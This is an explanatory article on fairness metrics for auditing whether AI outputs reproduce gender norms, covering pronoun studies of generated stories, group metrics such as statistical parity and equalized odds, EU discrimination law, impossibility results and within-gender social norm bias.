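# Fairness Metrics for Auditing AI Outputs That Reproduce Gender Norms

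## What does it mean for an AI output to reproduce a gender norm?

A fairness metric measures how far a system departs from a chosen standard of fair treatment. Auditors apply such metrics to AI systems that score job applicants, give advice, write stories and make pictures. Gender norms are shared expectations about how women and men behave or ought to behave. Because these systems learn from text, images and records that people made in societies with gender norms, their outputs can reproduce those norms. Measuring this requires first specifying which outputs reproduce a norm and why that would be a fault.

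An auditor can learn almost nothing from one story in which the nurse is a woman and the surgeon a man, because the story is neither false nor insulting and many hospitals look like that. For *Gender Representation of Health Care Professionals in Large Language Model–Generated Stories*, Menz, Kuderer and colleagues (2024) therefore collected 6,000 stories of 100 words about a doctor, a surgeon or a nurse from four language models, including GPT-4, and counted the pronouns. The nurse was "she" in 98 to 100% of the stories, depending on the model, and the surgeon in 36 to 80%. In US census data for 2022, women made up 88% of nurses and 18% of surgeons. The models almost never wrote a male nurse, but they wrote female surgeons at two to four times the real rate. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) compared six image models and found that most of them underrepresented women among surgeons. All six showed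 every nurse as a woman, and five showed 92 to 100% of surgeons as men.

We cannot tell from the counts alone which of these results is biased, because calling a result biased involves a judgement about what the outputs should have been. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that many never explained why the behaviour they measured was harmful, or to whom.

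### Norms, stereotypes and statistical differences

*Gender norms and social norms* (Cislaghi and Heise, 2019) defines gender norms as social norms that mark out "acceptable and appropriate actions for women and men" in a given group or society. A norm differs from a personal attitude. A man may have no objection to male nurses and still expect his friends to laugh if he became one, and the norm rests on that expectation. Cislaghi and Heise also locate norms outside people's minds, in institutions, the media and everyday interaction. This part of their account matters most for AI because a model has access only to the texts and records that people and institutions leave behind, not to anyone's private beliefs.

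Descriptive norms concern what people of a gender are seen to do, while prescriptive norms concern what others expect of them and disapprove of them for not doing. Koenig (2018), in *Comparing Prescriptive and Descriptive Gender Stereotypes About Children, Adults, and the Elderly*, calls both "stereotypes" but makes the same distinction and gives a practical test for it. Breaking a descriptive expectation causes surprise, while breaking a prescriptive one causes anger and often leads to dislike or a lost job. Her participants, from mostly white US samples, rated how desirable 21 characteristics were in males and females of different ages. Their ratings for adults followed the familiar expectations that women should be warm and cooperative and avoid dominance, and that men should be assertive and independent and avoid weakness.

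An output can break a descriptive norm while following a prescriptive one. For example, a story might make its surgeon a woman but portray her as notably gentle and self-effacing. Menz and colleagues may have found a case of this. When they asked for a story about an "arrogant", "impolite" or "unempathetic" surgeon or doctor, the share of women fell below 12% in every model. That fits the prescriptive norm that women should not be domineering. But "incompetent" had nearly the same effect, and incompetence is not a form of dominance, so the models may simply have been less likely to describe women with unflattering words in general.

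Stereotypes are narrower than norms. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, count an utterance as stereotyping when it presents the members of a group as alike and as different from another group, and treats the shared trait as a mark of truly belonging to the group. By this definition, even praise can be stereotyping ("women are natural carers"). Cheng, Mackey and colleagues (2021), in *Social Norm Bias*, point out that many gendered patterns in text are not stereotypes. For example, a biography that mentions a women's college almost certainly describes a woman, but this pattern doesn't depend on an overgeneralised belief.

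At that end of the range, a descriptive norm comes close to a plain statistical difference, such as 88% of American nurses being women. That figure would remain true even if nobody expected anything of nurses. People disagree sharply about when it is acceptable to act on such statistics, and model outputs reflect this disagreement. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and one as a nurse. They asked the models for the chance that the man was the doctor, before and after telling them that one of the two had performed surgery. The models' estimates came close to what probability theory requires, given the base rates the models had supplied. But when the models were asked to judge a person who had reasoned in the same way, their responses condemned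 that person more strongly than human participants had.

A correct estimate, though, does not justify a lopsided set of stories. If a model makes its best guess about each nurse separately, it will guess "woman" every time, so a workforce that is 88% women becomes 100% women in its stories, even though each guess is reasonable. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) shows that this tendency can be strong enough to distort grammar. Given the opening of a love story with the words "nurse and his partner", Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes twisted the sentence to make the nurse a woman.

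### Allocational and representational harm

Researchers distinguish two kinds of harm. Allocational harm is the loss of a good or opportunity, such as a job interview or a loan. Representational harm is being stereotyped, demeaned or left out in a system's output. A single error can cause both. Cheng, Mackey and colleagues consider software that predicts people's occupations from their online biographies so that recruiters can find candidates. If it fails to recognise a woman as a surgeon because her biography reads as feminine, she becomes invisible as a surgeon and never hears about the job.

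Papers in this literature often cite one harm as their motive and measure another. Of the 146 papers that Blodgett and colleagues surveyed, 30 gave allocational harm as a motive, but only four proposed a technique for measuring or reducing it. The rest mostly described a hypothetical path from a stereotyped word association to an unfair hiring decision. Blodgett and colleagues object partly because the path is unproven, and partly because this reasoning implies that stereotyping matters only if someone loses a job as a result.

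Corvi and colleagues also distinguish stereotyping, demeaning and erasing, which are things a system's output does, from the harm that results, which is that an unjust social hierarchy becomes more entrenched. An auditor who reads outputs sees the behaviour and infers the harm. This inference is a small step in their scheme, because they hold that producing the output is enough to entrench the hierarchy further. A reader who thinks that harm requires someone to be affected will want more evidence.

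*Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026) analysed 62,873 bedtime stories that 16 models wrote "for my daughter" or "for my son". Stories for sons used words of agency (acting and achieving) 8.5% more often than stories for daughters, and words of communion (warmth and belonging) 6.7% less often. These counts establish a difference in the direction of the stereotype, but the paper is careful not to conclude from them that the stories narrow what a girl gets to imagine. Both kinds of words appeared in more than 98% of the stories, whether they were for daughters or sons.

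### How a model picks up a norm

The simplest way a language model comes to reproduce a gender norm is by learning which words occur together. It learns to predict the next word from the words before it, so if "nurse" appears near "she" in most of its training text, it becomes more likely to produce "she" after "nurse". The early evidence for this came from word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers computed from the words around it. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues titled a paper after one association they found, *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* A year later, Caliskan and colleagues published a test that compares how close two sets of words are to two other sets, and showed that the associations in embeddings mirror those people hold.

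Systems that score people can also learn gender norms from the labels in their training data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes the usual process, in which a data scientist receives records of past cases, such as successful employees, and builds a program that predicts further cases. Someone decided which employees counted as successful. If managers marked down assertive women for being assertive, the labels contain a prescriptive norm, and a program that predicts those labels accurately has learned the norm along with whatever else the managers knew.

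After its initial training on text, a language model goes through post-training, the stages that shape how it answers. Developers often train it to score highly with a reward model, a second model that has learned from people's preferences to score answers. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) covers 16 reward models, 12 of which gave higher scores to sentences that matched a gender stereotype on a standard test, while none favoured the opposite. Yet post-training often makes women appear more in a model's outputs. In *SPAGBias* (2026), a study of which gender models associate with which places, the base version of Llama 3 8B strongly associated every place with men, and the version tuned to follow instructions shifted towards women for some places. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, 2026) found that each post-training stage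 of another open model, OLMo 3, raised the odds that it would assume a character was a woman. These results are compatible with the bias in reward models, because more women can appear in the outputs while the traits and jobs associated with them stay the same.

### The four choices in an audit

Every audit involves four choices, whether or not its report states them: which output to examine, which people or words to compare, which baseline to compare the result with, and which statistic to compute. Talat and Blodgett (2025), in *Ethics and Bias in Natural Language Processing*, similarly classify existing instruments by what they measure, how they compute it, what materials they use and what behaviour counts as ideal. The hospital stories show how much an audit's result depends on each choice.

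Menz and colleagues examined the pronouns in model outputs. On plain prompts, three of the four models they tested made most surgeons women, and an auditor could have stopped there, reassured. The share of surgeons who were women fell below 12% only when the researchers added adjectives to the prompt.

The comparison may be between occupations, as it is there, between a daughter and a son, as in the bedtime stories, or only among women. Cheng, Mackey and colleagues compare women with one another to ask whether a system rewards those who conform to a norm.

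A baseline is the distribution or treatment that an auditor compares an output with before calling it biased. In stories written by GPT-3.5, 36% of surgeons were women. That is too few if the baseline is an even split, but too many if it is the US workforce, where women's share of surgeons is half that.

The choice of statistic can also reverse a finding. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) had ten models write stories about characters in 106 occupations. Averaged over the occupations, every model wrote fewer male characters than would match either US labour data or people's ratings of how male each job seems, which suggests a tilt towards women. But rank correlations, which compare only the order of the occupations from most female to most male, showed that the models' order agreed well with both lists. In all ten models, it agreed better with the ratings,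 which measure the stereotype, than with the labour data.

### Notation and basic rates

For systems that make a yes-or-no decision about people, three symbols are enough. A is the person's gender. Y is the recorded label, with Y = 1 if the records mark the person as suitable, creditworthy or whatever the system is meant to predict. Ŷ (read "Y-hat") is the model's output, with Ŷ = 1 for the favourable one. P(… | …) means the probability of what stands before the bar among the cases described after it. For each gender a, an auditor can then compute:

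- the selection rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a): the share of the group that receives the favourable output;
- the true positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a): the share of those with a positive label whom the model selects;
- the false positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a): the share of those with a negative label whom the model selects anyway.

The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry defines the last term as the number of mistaken selections divided by the number of people selected, which technical papers usually call the false discovery rate. An invented case, in which a model draws up a shortlist from 100 women and 100 men who applied, shows how the rates can differ.

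| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Label "suitable" (Y = 1) | 40 | 60 |
| On the shortlist (Ŷ = 1) | 30 | 52 |
| On the shortlist with label "suitable" | 24 | 48 |
| Selection rate | 30% | 52% |
| True positive rate | 24/40 = 60% | 48/60 = 80% |
| False positive rate | 6/60 = 10% | 4/40 = 10% |

The model appears to treat men and women equally by its false positive rate, but not by the other two measures. Y also reflects only what the records contain. If past recruiters overlooked suitable women, those women are among the 60 with a negative label, and rejecting them counts as correct.

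Stories and pictures fit this notation less well. An invented nurse has no correct gender, so there is no Y, and the true and false positive rates are undefined. Gender is also part of the output rather than the input, so the auditor measures the share of invented nurses who are women and compares it with a baseline.

A could take many values, but in most audits it takes two, mainly because few datasets record how people identify. Auditors instead infer gender from pronouns or first names. Cheng, Mackey and colleagues worked with 397,340 biographies that used "she" or "he", and could add only a small separate collection with non-binary pronouns. Menz and colleagues set aside stories that used "they", and Chen and colleagues dropped characters whose names their software rated as neutral. These choices are statistically defensible because very small groups give unstable rates, but together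 they remove non-binary people from the measurement. Inferring gender from names or pronouns can also misclassify transgender people whose recorded name or pronoun is out of date.

Comparing outputs about women with outputs about men misses problems specific to the people this comparison leaves out. Talat and Blodgett cite evidence that language models routinely misgender transgender and non-binary people. In *What ChatGPT Tells Us about Gender*, Gross (2023) asked an early ChatGPT for the typical traits of boys, of girls and of a non-binary person. It described boys as independent and interested in technical fields, and girls as empathetic and creative. Its list for the non-binary person covered only matters of gender, such as pronouns, dysphoria and activism.

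## Which group fairness metrics detect a gender norm in the data?

A model can predict its labels perfectly and still reproduce a gender norm, because the labels can contain that norm. Group fairness metrics compare a rate for women with the same rate for men. Whether a metric can detect the norm depends mainly on whether it treats the labels as correct.

At a hypothetical company, managers review 1,000 men and 1,000 women for promotion and label 400 of the men and 200 of the women suitable. The company trains a model on these labels, and the model copies them all exactly. Real models are rarely this accurate, but the assumption rules out model error, so any difference between women and men in the outputs must come from the labels.

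### Statistical parity, equalized odds and predictive parity

Statistical parity holds when women and men receive the favourable output at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = woman) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = man).

The model selects 20% of the women and 40% of the men, so it fails statistical parity. The impact ratio, which is the women's selection rate divided by the men's, is 0.5. US regulators have treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination. Kirat, Tambou and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems*, trace this "four-fifths rule" to Californian guidelines of 1972 and federal ones of 1978. To reach 0.8, the company would have to promote 120 more women. The threshold is only a rule of thumb, but Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, cite evidence that vendors of hiring software treat it as a hard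 limit.

Equalized odds requires women and men to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = woman) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = man), for y = 1 and for y = 0.

Predictive parity concerns the people whom the model selects. The same share of them must have a positive label, whatever their gender:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = woman) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = man).

Calibration extends this idea to models that give scores. If a model is calibrated for both genders, 70% of the women and 70% of the men with a score of 0.7 have a positive label.

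| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 200/1,000 = 20% | 400/1,000 = 40% |
| True positive rate | 200/200 = 100% | 400/400 = 100% |
| False positive rate | 0/800 = 0% | 0/600 = 0% |
| Selected people with a positive label | 200/200 = 100% | 400/400 = 100% |

An auditor who checked only equalized odds and predictive parity would find no difference, whether the managers had judged everyone accurately or had overlooked 200 women who were as good as the men they chose.

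Something similar may have happened at Amazon, which in 2017 was developing software to select résumés. The software marked applicants down for signs that they were women, such as membership of a women's chess team. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*, point out that the software was not necessarily less accurate for women than for men. It had learned from Amazon's past hiring for technical jobs, which had mostly gone to men. They offer two explanations for this pattern. Managers may have underrated capable women, in which case the labels mismeasured ability. Or other people may have discouraged women from technical work long before they applied, leaving fewer suitable female candidates.

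Equalized odds may not reveal a problem in either situation, because a model can have equal error rates and still reproduce the recorded outcomes. A gap in selection rates could appear in both, but an auditor could not tell from its size which explanation was right, or whether a gender norm was involved.

### What a conditioning variable can hide

An employer with an impact ratio of 0.5 can reply that the women and men differed in some way that mattered for the job. Conditional demographic disparity puts this reply to the test. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, propose dividing people into strata by a conditioning variable C, such as job grade, and comparing women's share of the rejected with their share of the accepted in each stratum. The comparison can be written as a difference:

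P(A = woman | Ŷ = 0, C = c) − P(A = woman | Ŷ = 1, C = c).

A positive difference means women make up a larger share of the rejected than of the accepted in stratum c. The difference is zero exactly when women and men in the stratum have the same selection rate. To get one figure for the whole company, the auditor averages the differences across strata, weighting each stratum by the number of people in it.

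In the promotion case without strata, women are 57% of the people the model rejects and 33% of those it selects. Suppose the auditor now divides the employees by whether they have ever taken a long break from work.

| | Unbroken careers | Broken careers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Women | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Men selected | 360 (60%) | 40 (10%) | 400 (40%) |
| Women selected | 120 (60%) | 80 (10%) | 200 (20%) |
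| Women's share of the selected | 25% | 67% | 33% |
| Women's share of the rejected | 25% | 67% | 57% |

The disparity has disappeared, although the decisions have not changed. Women and men with the same kind of career have the same chance of promotion, and the whole gap now comes from 80% of the women having had a break, compared with only 40% of the men.

Whether this clears the company depends on why the women took breaks. If families and employers expected mothers rather than fathers to look after children, a prescriptive norm had already sorted employees into the two strata before any manager judged them. Conditioning on career history then leaves out the part of the gap that the norm produced. Men who took breaks are also penalized, since only 40 of 400 are promoted, but the penalty affects twice as many women.

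Conditioning on another variable would lead to the opposite conclusion about the same decisions. Suppose the company has two offices, each with 500 of the women and 500 of the men, and the model selects 20% of the women and 40% of the men in both. Conditioning on the office leaves the disparity unchanged. An auditor could truthfully report either result as conditional demographic disparity.

The best-known real case has the same structure. In a study published in 1975, Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell examined graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, which had admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. They found no department with a significant bias against women. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants.

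*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* analyses public figures for six of the departments. Women made up 32% of the people admitted and 46% of those rejected, but after conditioning on department the shares were 42% and 40%, a slight advantage for women. This is good evidence that departments did not favour men over women who had applied for the same subject. It doesn't explain why women and men applied for different subjects, which may be partly due to expectations about which subjects suit women. The paper leaves courts to decide which conditioning variables are reasonable and how much disparity is too much.

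### Metrics that a perfect copy always passes

The exercise with the copied labels can serve as a general test. In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell call a metric bias-preserving if a model that predicts every label correctly is certain to satisfy it. To apply the test, one replaces Ŷ with Y in the metric's formula and checks whether the result is trivially true. For equalized odds it is, because everyone with a positive label has a positive label, whatever their gender. For statistical parity the replacement gives

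P(Y = 1 | A = woman) = P(Y = 1 | A = man),

which is true only if the managers approved women and men at the same rate. Metrics that a perfect copy can fail are bias-transforming.

Wachter and colleagues applied the test to 20 metrics from a 2018 review and classified 13 as bias-preserving. Eleven of these pass the test outright, including equalized odds, predictive parity and calibration. The other two prohibit direct use of gender, so a model that reproduces every label satisfies them only if it can do so without that information. The seven bias-transforming metrics include statistical parity, its conditional version and counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person would have received the same result had their gender been different.

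The term "bias-transforming" can mislead, because a perfect copy of the labels does not always fail such a metric. For example, the company's copied labels pass conditional parity when the auditor conditions on career history. Wachter and colleagues observe that equalized odds is itself a form of conditional parity, with the label as the conditioning variable. Conditioning on another variable instead therefore helps only if the norm has affected that variable less than the label.

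They acknowledge that developers may pick variables that make their systems look good. They propose publishing the chosen variables alongside the results so that regulators and the people affected can challenge the choice. They also call career breaks a gender-biased proxy for job performance and suggest that a model could give them less weight. On that view, the auditor of the invented company should not treat career history as a neutral explanation for the gap.

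Bias-preserving metrics are still useful. When the labels are certain, as with biopsy results, a difference in error rates shows that a model serves one group worse. During development, these metrics also reveal mistakes that a model adds to those already in its data. They are harder to check once a system is in use, because they require labels for the people it turned down. A bank, for example, doesn't find out whether rejected applicants would have repaid a loan unless it lends to some of them anyway. Statistical parity is easier to check because it requires only a record of the decisions.

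Later work has extended the distinction from groups to individuals. *Privilege Scores* (2025) assumes that the status quo is not neutral and estimates, with a confidence interval, how much privilege each person has in a decision because of a protected attribute.

### Does EU law favour one kind of metric?

Wachter and colleagues prefer bias-transforming metrics for decisions about people, arguing mainly from EU non-discrimination law. The law prohibits direct discrimination, which means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as sex. It also prohibits indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without an objective justification. A rule that police recruits must be at least 1.70 metres tall applies to everyone but excludes most women.

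The ban on direct discrimination expresses formal equality, or treating like cases alike. Wachter and colleagues argue that the law as a whole aims at substantive equality, which takes account of people's unequal starting positions and seeks to change them. They base this on the ban on indirect discrimination, judgments of the EU's Court of Justice and legal scholarship. They argue that bias-preserving metrics serve only formal equality because these metrics take past decisions as the standard.

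They claim that an employer who relies on equalized odds where a significant, unjustified disparity is already known gives claimants prima facie evidence of discrimination, which is enough for a court to presume it. The employer must then rebut the presumption or show that the disparity serves a legitimate aim by necessary and proportionate means. They do not claim that using such a metric is illegal.

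*Bilka-Kaufhaus*, a case that Weerts and colleagues describe, suggests how this reasoning would apply to career breaks. The company admitted only full-time employees to a pension scheme. An auditor who conditioned on working hours would have found no disparity, since the rule treated part-time women and part-time men alike. The Court nevertheless held that the rule could discriminate indirectly against women if disproportionately more women than men worked part-time and the company had no objective justification for using working hours, the auditor's conditioning variable, as a criterion. The answer might differ in the US, where Kirat and colleagues report that courts have refused to apply the equivalent doctrine, disparate impact, to part-time work.

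Weerts and colleagues agree that the ban on indirect discrimination can serve substantive equality, but deny that compliance can be reduced to a metric or threshold. The Court rarely relies on statistics, and when it does, it applies no consistent cut-off. In *Seymour-Smith*, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women had worked long enough to claim compensation for dismissal. The Court did not consider the women's share, on its face, considerably smaller.

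The direction of a gap can also matter. *YS v NK* concerned a cut to unusually large pensions, which affected more men than women. The Advocate General, who advises the Court, attributed this to men's higher pay and greater presence in management. She thought the cut required less justification because it did not deepen an existing inequality between the sexes. The size of a gap in selection rates does not show which sex is behind, so it is not enough to apply this reasoning.

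Weerts and colleagues also warn about the effects of building a metric into a system as a constraint. The invented company could achieve statistical parity by turning down 200 of the 400 men, which would make both selection rates 20% without benefiting any woman. Under the Court's case law, however, the disadvantaged group should generally receive what the favoured group already has. Setting a lower threshold for women would avoid that problem, but it might conflict with the Court's strict limits on quotas.

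Even when the metric is fixed, results can vary by dataset. In *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws*, Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues (2023) trained models under a statistical parity constraint on three standard datasets and also examined their conditional disparity. The method performed differently on each dataset.

*Co-designing for Compliance* (2026), on monitoring hiring software, notes that a court may find discrimination where a metric shows none, and may accept a disparity that has a good justification. Wachter and colleagues would agree, since they offer conditional demographic disparity as evidence for judges to interpret. They disagree with Weerts and colleagues on a narrower question, which is whether the law's aims favour one family of metrics in general. Weerts and colleagues think that formal equality is enough in some contexts, so they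 want those who choose a metric to explain why a particular distribution of benefits and burdens is right in that case. Their objection is persuasive against treating any metric as a legal test, but it does much less to undermine the point that equalized odds cannot reveal a norm in the labels.

### Why a model cannot satisfy every metric

When the labels favour one gender, it is mathematically impossible to satisfy all the metrics at once, so an auditor has to choose among them.

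Let p be the base rate, the share of a group with a positive label. Write TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates, and PPV for the share of selected people who have a positive label, which predictive parity requires to be equal. In a group of N people, the model correctly selects p × TPR × N and mistakenly selects (1 − p) × FPR × N. The ratio of mistaken to correct selections is also (1 − PPV)/PPV. Combining these expressions gives an identity that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses to explain the conflict:

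FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

Suppose the company replaces its perfect model with one that makes errors. The new model selects 300 of the 400 men labelled suitable and 150 of the 200 women labelled suitable, so the true positive rate is 75% for both groups. It also selects 100 men and 50 women labelled unsuitable, so PPV is 75% for both. The false positive rate is then 100/600, or about 17%, for men and 50/800, or about 6%, for women. Because the base rates differ (40% for men and 20% for women), no adjustment can equalise all three metrics as long as the model selects some people labelled suitable and some labelled unsuitable.

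A perfect copy is an exception because it makes no mistaken selections. Its PPV is 1, so the middle factor in the identity is zero, which makes the false positive rate zero for both genders, whatever their base rates.

Statistical parity offers no such escape. A group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If equalized odds holds, TPR and FPR are the same for both genders, and the gap between their selection rates is

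(p for men − p for women) × (TPR − FPR).

For the perfect copy this is 0.2 × (1 − 0), the full gap in the labels. A model that satisfies equalized odds can close the gap only if its TPR equals its FPR, which means it selects people with positive and negative labels at the same rate.

Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove a general version for models that give scores. They consider three conditions:

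- independence: women and men have the same distribution of scores;
- separation: they have the same distribution of scores among people with the same label;
- sufficiency: a given score goes with the same share of positive labels for both.

When base rates differ between groups, an informative but imperfect score can satisfy at most one of independence, separation and sufficiency. A perfect score satisfies separation and sufficiency but fails independence. Researchers studying educational and employment tests found similar conflicts in the 1960s and 1970s. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan published the modern results in 2017, as did Chouldechova in a separate paper. Both papers followed a dispute over COMPAS, software that US courts used to predict reoffending.

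Wachter and colleagues infer from the exception for perfect models that the conflict among bias-preserving metrics is about how a model should distribute its mistakes, and that better predictions would reduce it. Better predictions would not resolve the conflict between these metrics and statistical parity, because that conflict comes from the labels. Much of the debate about incompatible metrics therefore has little bearing on whether an audit can detect a gender norm.

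Smola and Smola prove that no finite list of metrics can certify a model as fair. If the data for women and men differ at all, the two groups can match on every metric in the list and still differ on another. Any difference between the groups counts as unfair here, including differences that harm nobody. The theorem is a good reason not to treat a passed checklist as proof of fairness, but it doesn't help determine which of the remaining differences matter.

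### When should selection rates be equal?

An auditor can use statistical parity to find a gap without believing the gap must be closed. Whether developers should enforce parity is a separate moral question. Hertweck and colleagues reject the view that they should do so whenever injustice caused the gap.

Hertweck and colleagues distinguish the potential people are born with, the abilities they develop and the records others make of those abilities. Measurement bias arises when equally able people have unequal records. "Life's bias" arises earlier, when people with equal potential develop unequal abilities because of their circumstances. Hertweck and colleagues illustrate both with a lending example from the philosopher Reuben Binns. Women might have worse credit histories because lenders were more lenient when men paid late, which is measurement bias. Or women might find repayment harder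 because they are more often single parents, which is life's bias.

The promotion case could involve both kinds of bias. Managers who mark down assertive women create measurement bias. If a woman has years less experience because people expected her to stay at home, that is life's bias, and her lower rating may be accurate.

Not every such influence is unjust, and theories of justice disagree about which ones are. The principle that Hertweck and colleagues test therefore requires statistical parity if and only if the groups have equal potential and the gap comes from measurement bias or unjust life's bias. They offer one counterexample to the "if" and another to the "only if".

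A severe congenital disorder could be more common in one group because discrimination has forced its members to live near polluting factories. Suppose a treatment before birth prevents the disorder but causes recurrent migraines, and a test predicts perfectly who needs it. The disadvantaged group will receive the treatment more often, which violates statistical parity, and the cause of the disparity is unjust. Yet everyone who needs the treatment gets it, and everyone else avoids the migraines. Enforcing parity would mean treating someone who is healthy or leaving someone ill, and nobody would be better off.

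The other counterexample concerns drones that rescue people from a flood. One group lives mostly in a dense city and another mostly in the suburbs, and nothing unjust led them to live there. Sending the drones where they will save the most people makes city residents ten times as likely to be rescued as suburban residents. Hertweck and colleagues hold that fairness still requires moving some way towards equal chances, even if somewhat fewer people are saved. They concede that this case is less conclusive, and a reader who thinks rescuers should save as many people as possible will reject it.

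The disorder example is convincing, but it is unusual because nobody wants a treatment they don't need. Most candidates do want a promotion, so a woman held back by a norm has a complaint that the patients lack. Hertweck and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that many apparent benefits can harm their recipients, such as a place at a university that is too demanding for the student. Wachter and colleagues make a similar point about lending. If a bank equalised its approval rates while one group still earned less, some members of that group would receive loans they could not repay, and the resulting bankruptcies would deepen the inequality.

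The right response to an impact ratio of 0.5 therefore depends on how the gap arose. If the managers underrated women who could do the job, the company should correct the labels and promote more women. If a career break has no effect on how well people work, the company should stop counting breaks against anyone. If breaks have left some women without experience the job requires, promoting them at once could set them up to fail, and the company might help them more by providing that experience first.

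## Can a model pass group metrics and still reward conformity to gender norms?

A group metric reduces all the women in a dataset to one rate, so it does not show which women a model selects. A recruiting model could recognise female and male surgeons at the same rate and still pass over the women whose biographies read as most feminine. Cheng, Mackey and colleagues call this social norm bias, a link within one gender between a model's scores and how closely a person conforms to gender norms. Conformity can raise or lower a woman's score. She may benefit from writing about herself as men do in a mostly male occupation, and from sounding conventionally feminine in a mostly female one.

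### Measuring the link

Cheng, Mackey and colleagues took their 397,340 biographies from Bias in Bios, a public dataset that De-Arteaga and colleagues collected from the web. The biographies cover 28 occupations, and the occupation model predicts each person's job title from the sentences that come after the title.

To measure how feminine each biography reads, the researchers removed pronouns, names and titles such as "Mr", then trained a second model, the norm scorer, to predict which pronoun the biography had used. The norm scorer's estimated probability of "she" is the femininity score.

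Without an adjustment, the scorer could have learned that nurses are usually women and rated every nurse as feminine. To prevent this, the researchers gave women and men equal total weight within each occupation. If an occupation had 900 "he" biographies and 100 "she" biographies, each "he" biography would count one-ninth as much as each "she" biography.

The last step takes only the women in one occupation. It ranks them by femininity score and again by the probability that the occupation model gives to their true job, and computes Spearman's rank correlation between the two orders:

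r = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of women and d is the difference between a woman's two ranks. (The formula assumes no ties.) An r of 1 means the orders are the same, and −1 means one reverses the other. Five invented surgeons, all women, show how it works.

| Surgeon | Femininity score (rank) | Model's "surgeon" score (rank) | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 (1) | 0.9 (5) | 16 |
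| B | 0.35 (2) | 0.7 (3) | 1 |
| C | 0.50 (3) | 0.8 (4) | 1 |
| D | 0.65 (4) | 0.5 (2) | 4 |
| E | 0.80 (5) | 0.4 (1) | 16 |

The squared differences add up to 38, so r = 1 − 228/120 = −0.9. The more feminine a surgeon's biography is, the lower the model tends to rate the likelihood that she is a surgeon.

Suppose the model recognises anyone who scores above 0.75 as a surgeon. That includes 40% of the female surgeons (A and C) and, say, 80% of the male surgeons. The developer can close this gap by lowering the women's threshold to 0.45, so that the model also recognises B and D. The true positive rates are then equal, as equalized odds requires. But the scores haven't changed, so r is still −0.9, and the one woman left out is E, whose biography reads as the most feminine.

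### What fairness methods left in place

Cheng, Mackey and colleagues compared several ways of making the occupation model fairer. For their group metric, they took the gap between women's and men's true positive rates in each of the 28 occupations, squared the gaps, averaged them and took the square root. Squaring gives large gaps extra weight.

They also needed to combine 28 values of r into one figure. For this they computed a second rank correlation, across occupations, between r and the share of biographies that belong to women. A high value means that the more male an occupation is, the more the model tends to favour women who read as masculine, and the more female it is, the more it tends to favour women who read as feminine. These are the results for models that represent a biography by the average of its word embeddings:

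| Method | Group gap | Cross-occupation norm measure | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-processing: a separate threshold for each gender | 0 | 0.85 | 97% |
| Decoupling: a separate model for each gender | 0.060 | 0.82 | 94% |
| Reweighting the training data | 0.061 | 0.77 | 94% |
| Reductions: retraining with adjusted penalties for errors | 0.035 | 0.59 | 88% |
| Adversarial training | 0.15 | 0.55 | 97% |

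Post-processing does better than adversarial training on the group gap but worse on the norm measure, so an auditor who looked only at the gap would choose post-processing and reject adversarial training. Post-processing leaves the norm measure unchanged at 0.85 because lowering the threshold did not change surgeon E's place in the ranking. Adversarial training sets the occupation model against a second model trained to predict each person's gender from the first model's predictions. This discourages the occupation model from using any gendered patterns, but it does not directly equalise true positive rates. The two aims can be compatible, since reductions did fairly well on both, though with lower accuracy.

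The figure of 0.85 measures how closely two orderings of occupations agree, not how strong the bias is. Take three occupations in which women's shares are 15%, 50% and 90%. The cross-occupation measure is 1 whether the values of r are −0.6, 0 and 0.6 or −0.02, 0 and 0.02, although in the second case hardly anyone's score would depend on conforming to a norm. An audit should therefore also report r for each occupation. For the 10,677 professors whose biographies used "she", r was between −0.01 and −0.02 in three of the word-embedding models.

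### What the norm scorer can miss

The scorer predicted the correct pronoun 68% of the time. A weak scorer distinguishes noisily between individuals, which tends to pull r towards zero. Perfect accuracy would not have been ideal either, because a scorer with complete certainty about every woman would give them all the same score, leaving no variation to correlate.

Text seems to carry only a weak signal of gender once the obvious markers are removed. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) examines medical residency recommendation letters after researchers replaced names and pronouns with female ones. Models still identified the applicant's gender with 63% accuracy, and with 60% after the researchers also masked the most revealing words.

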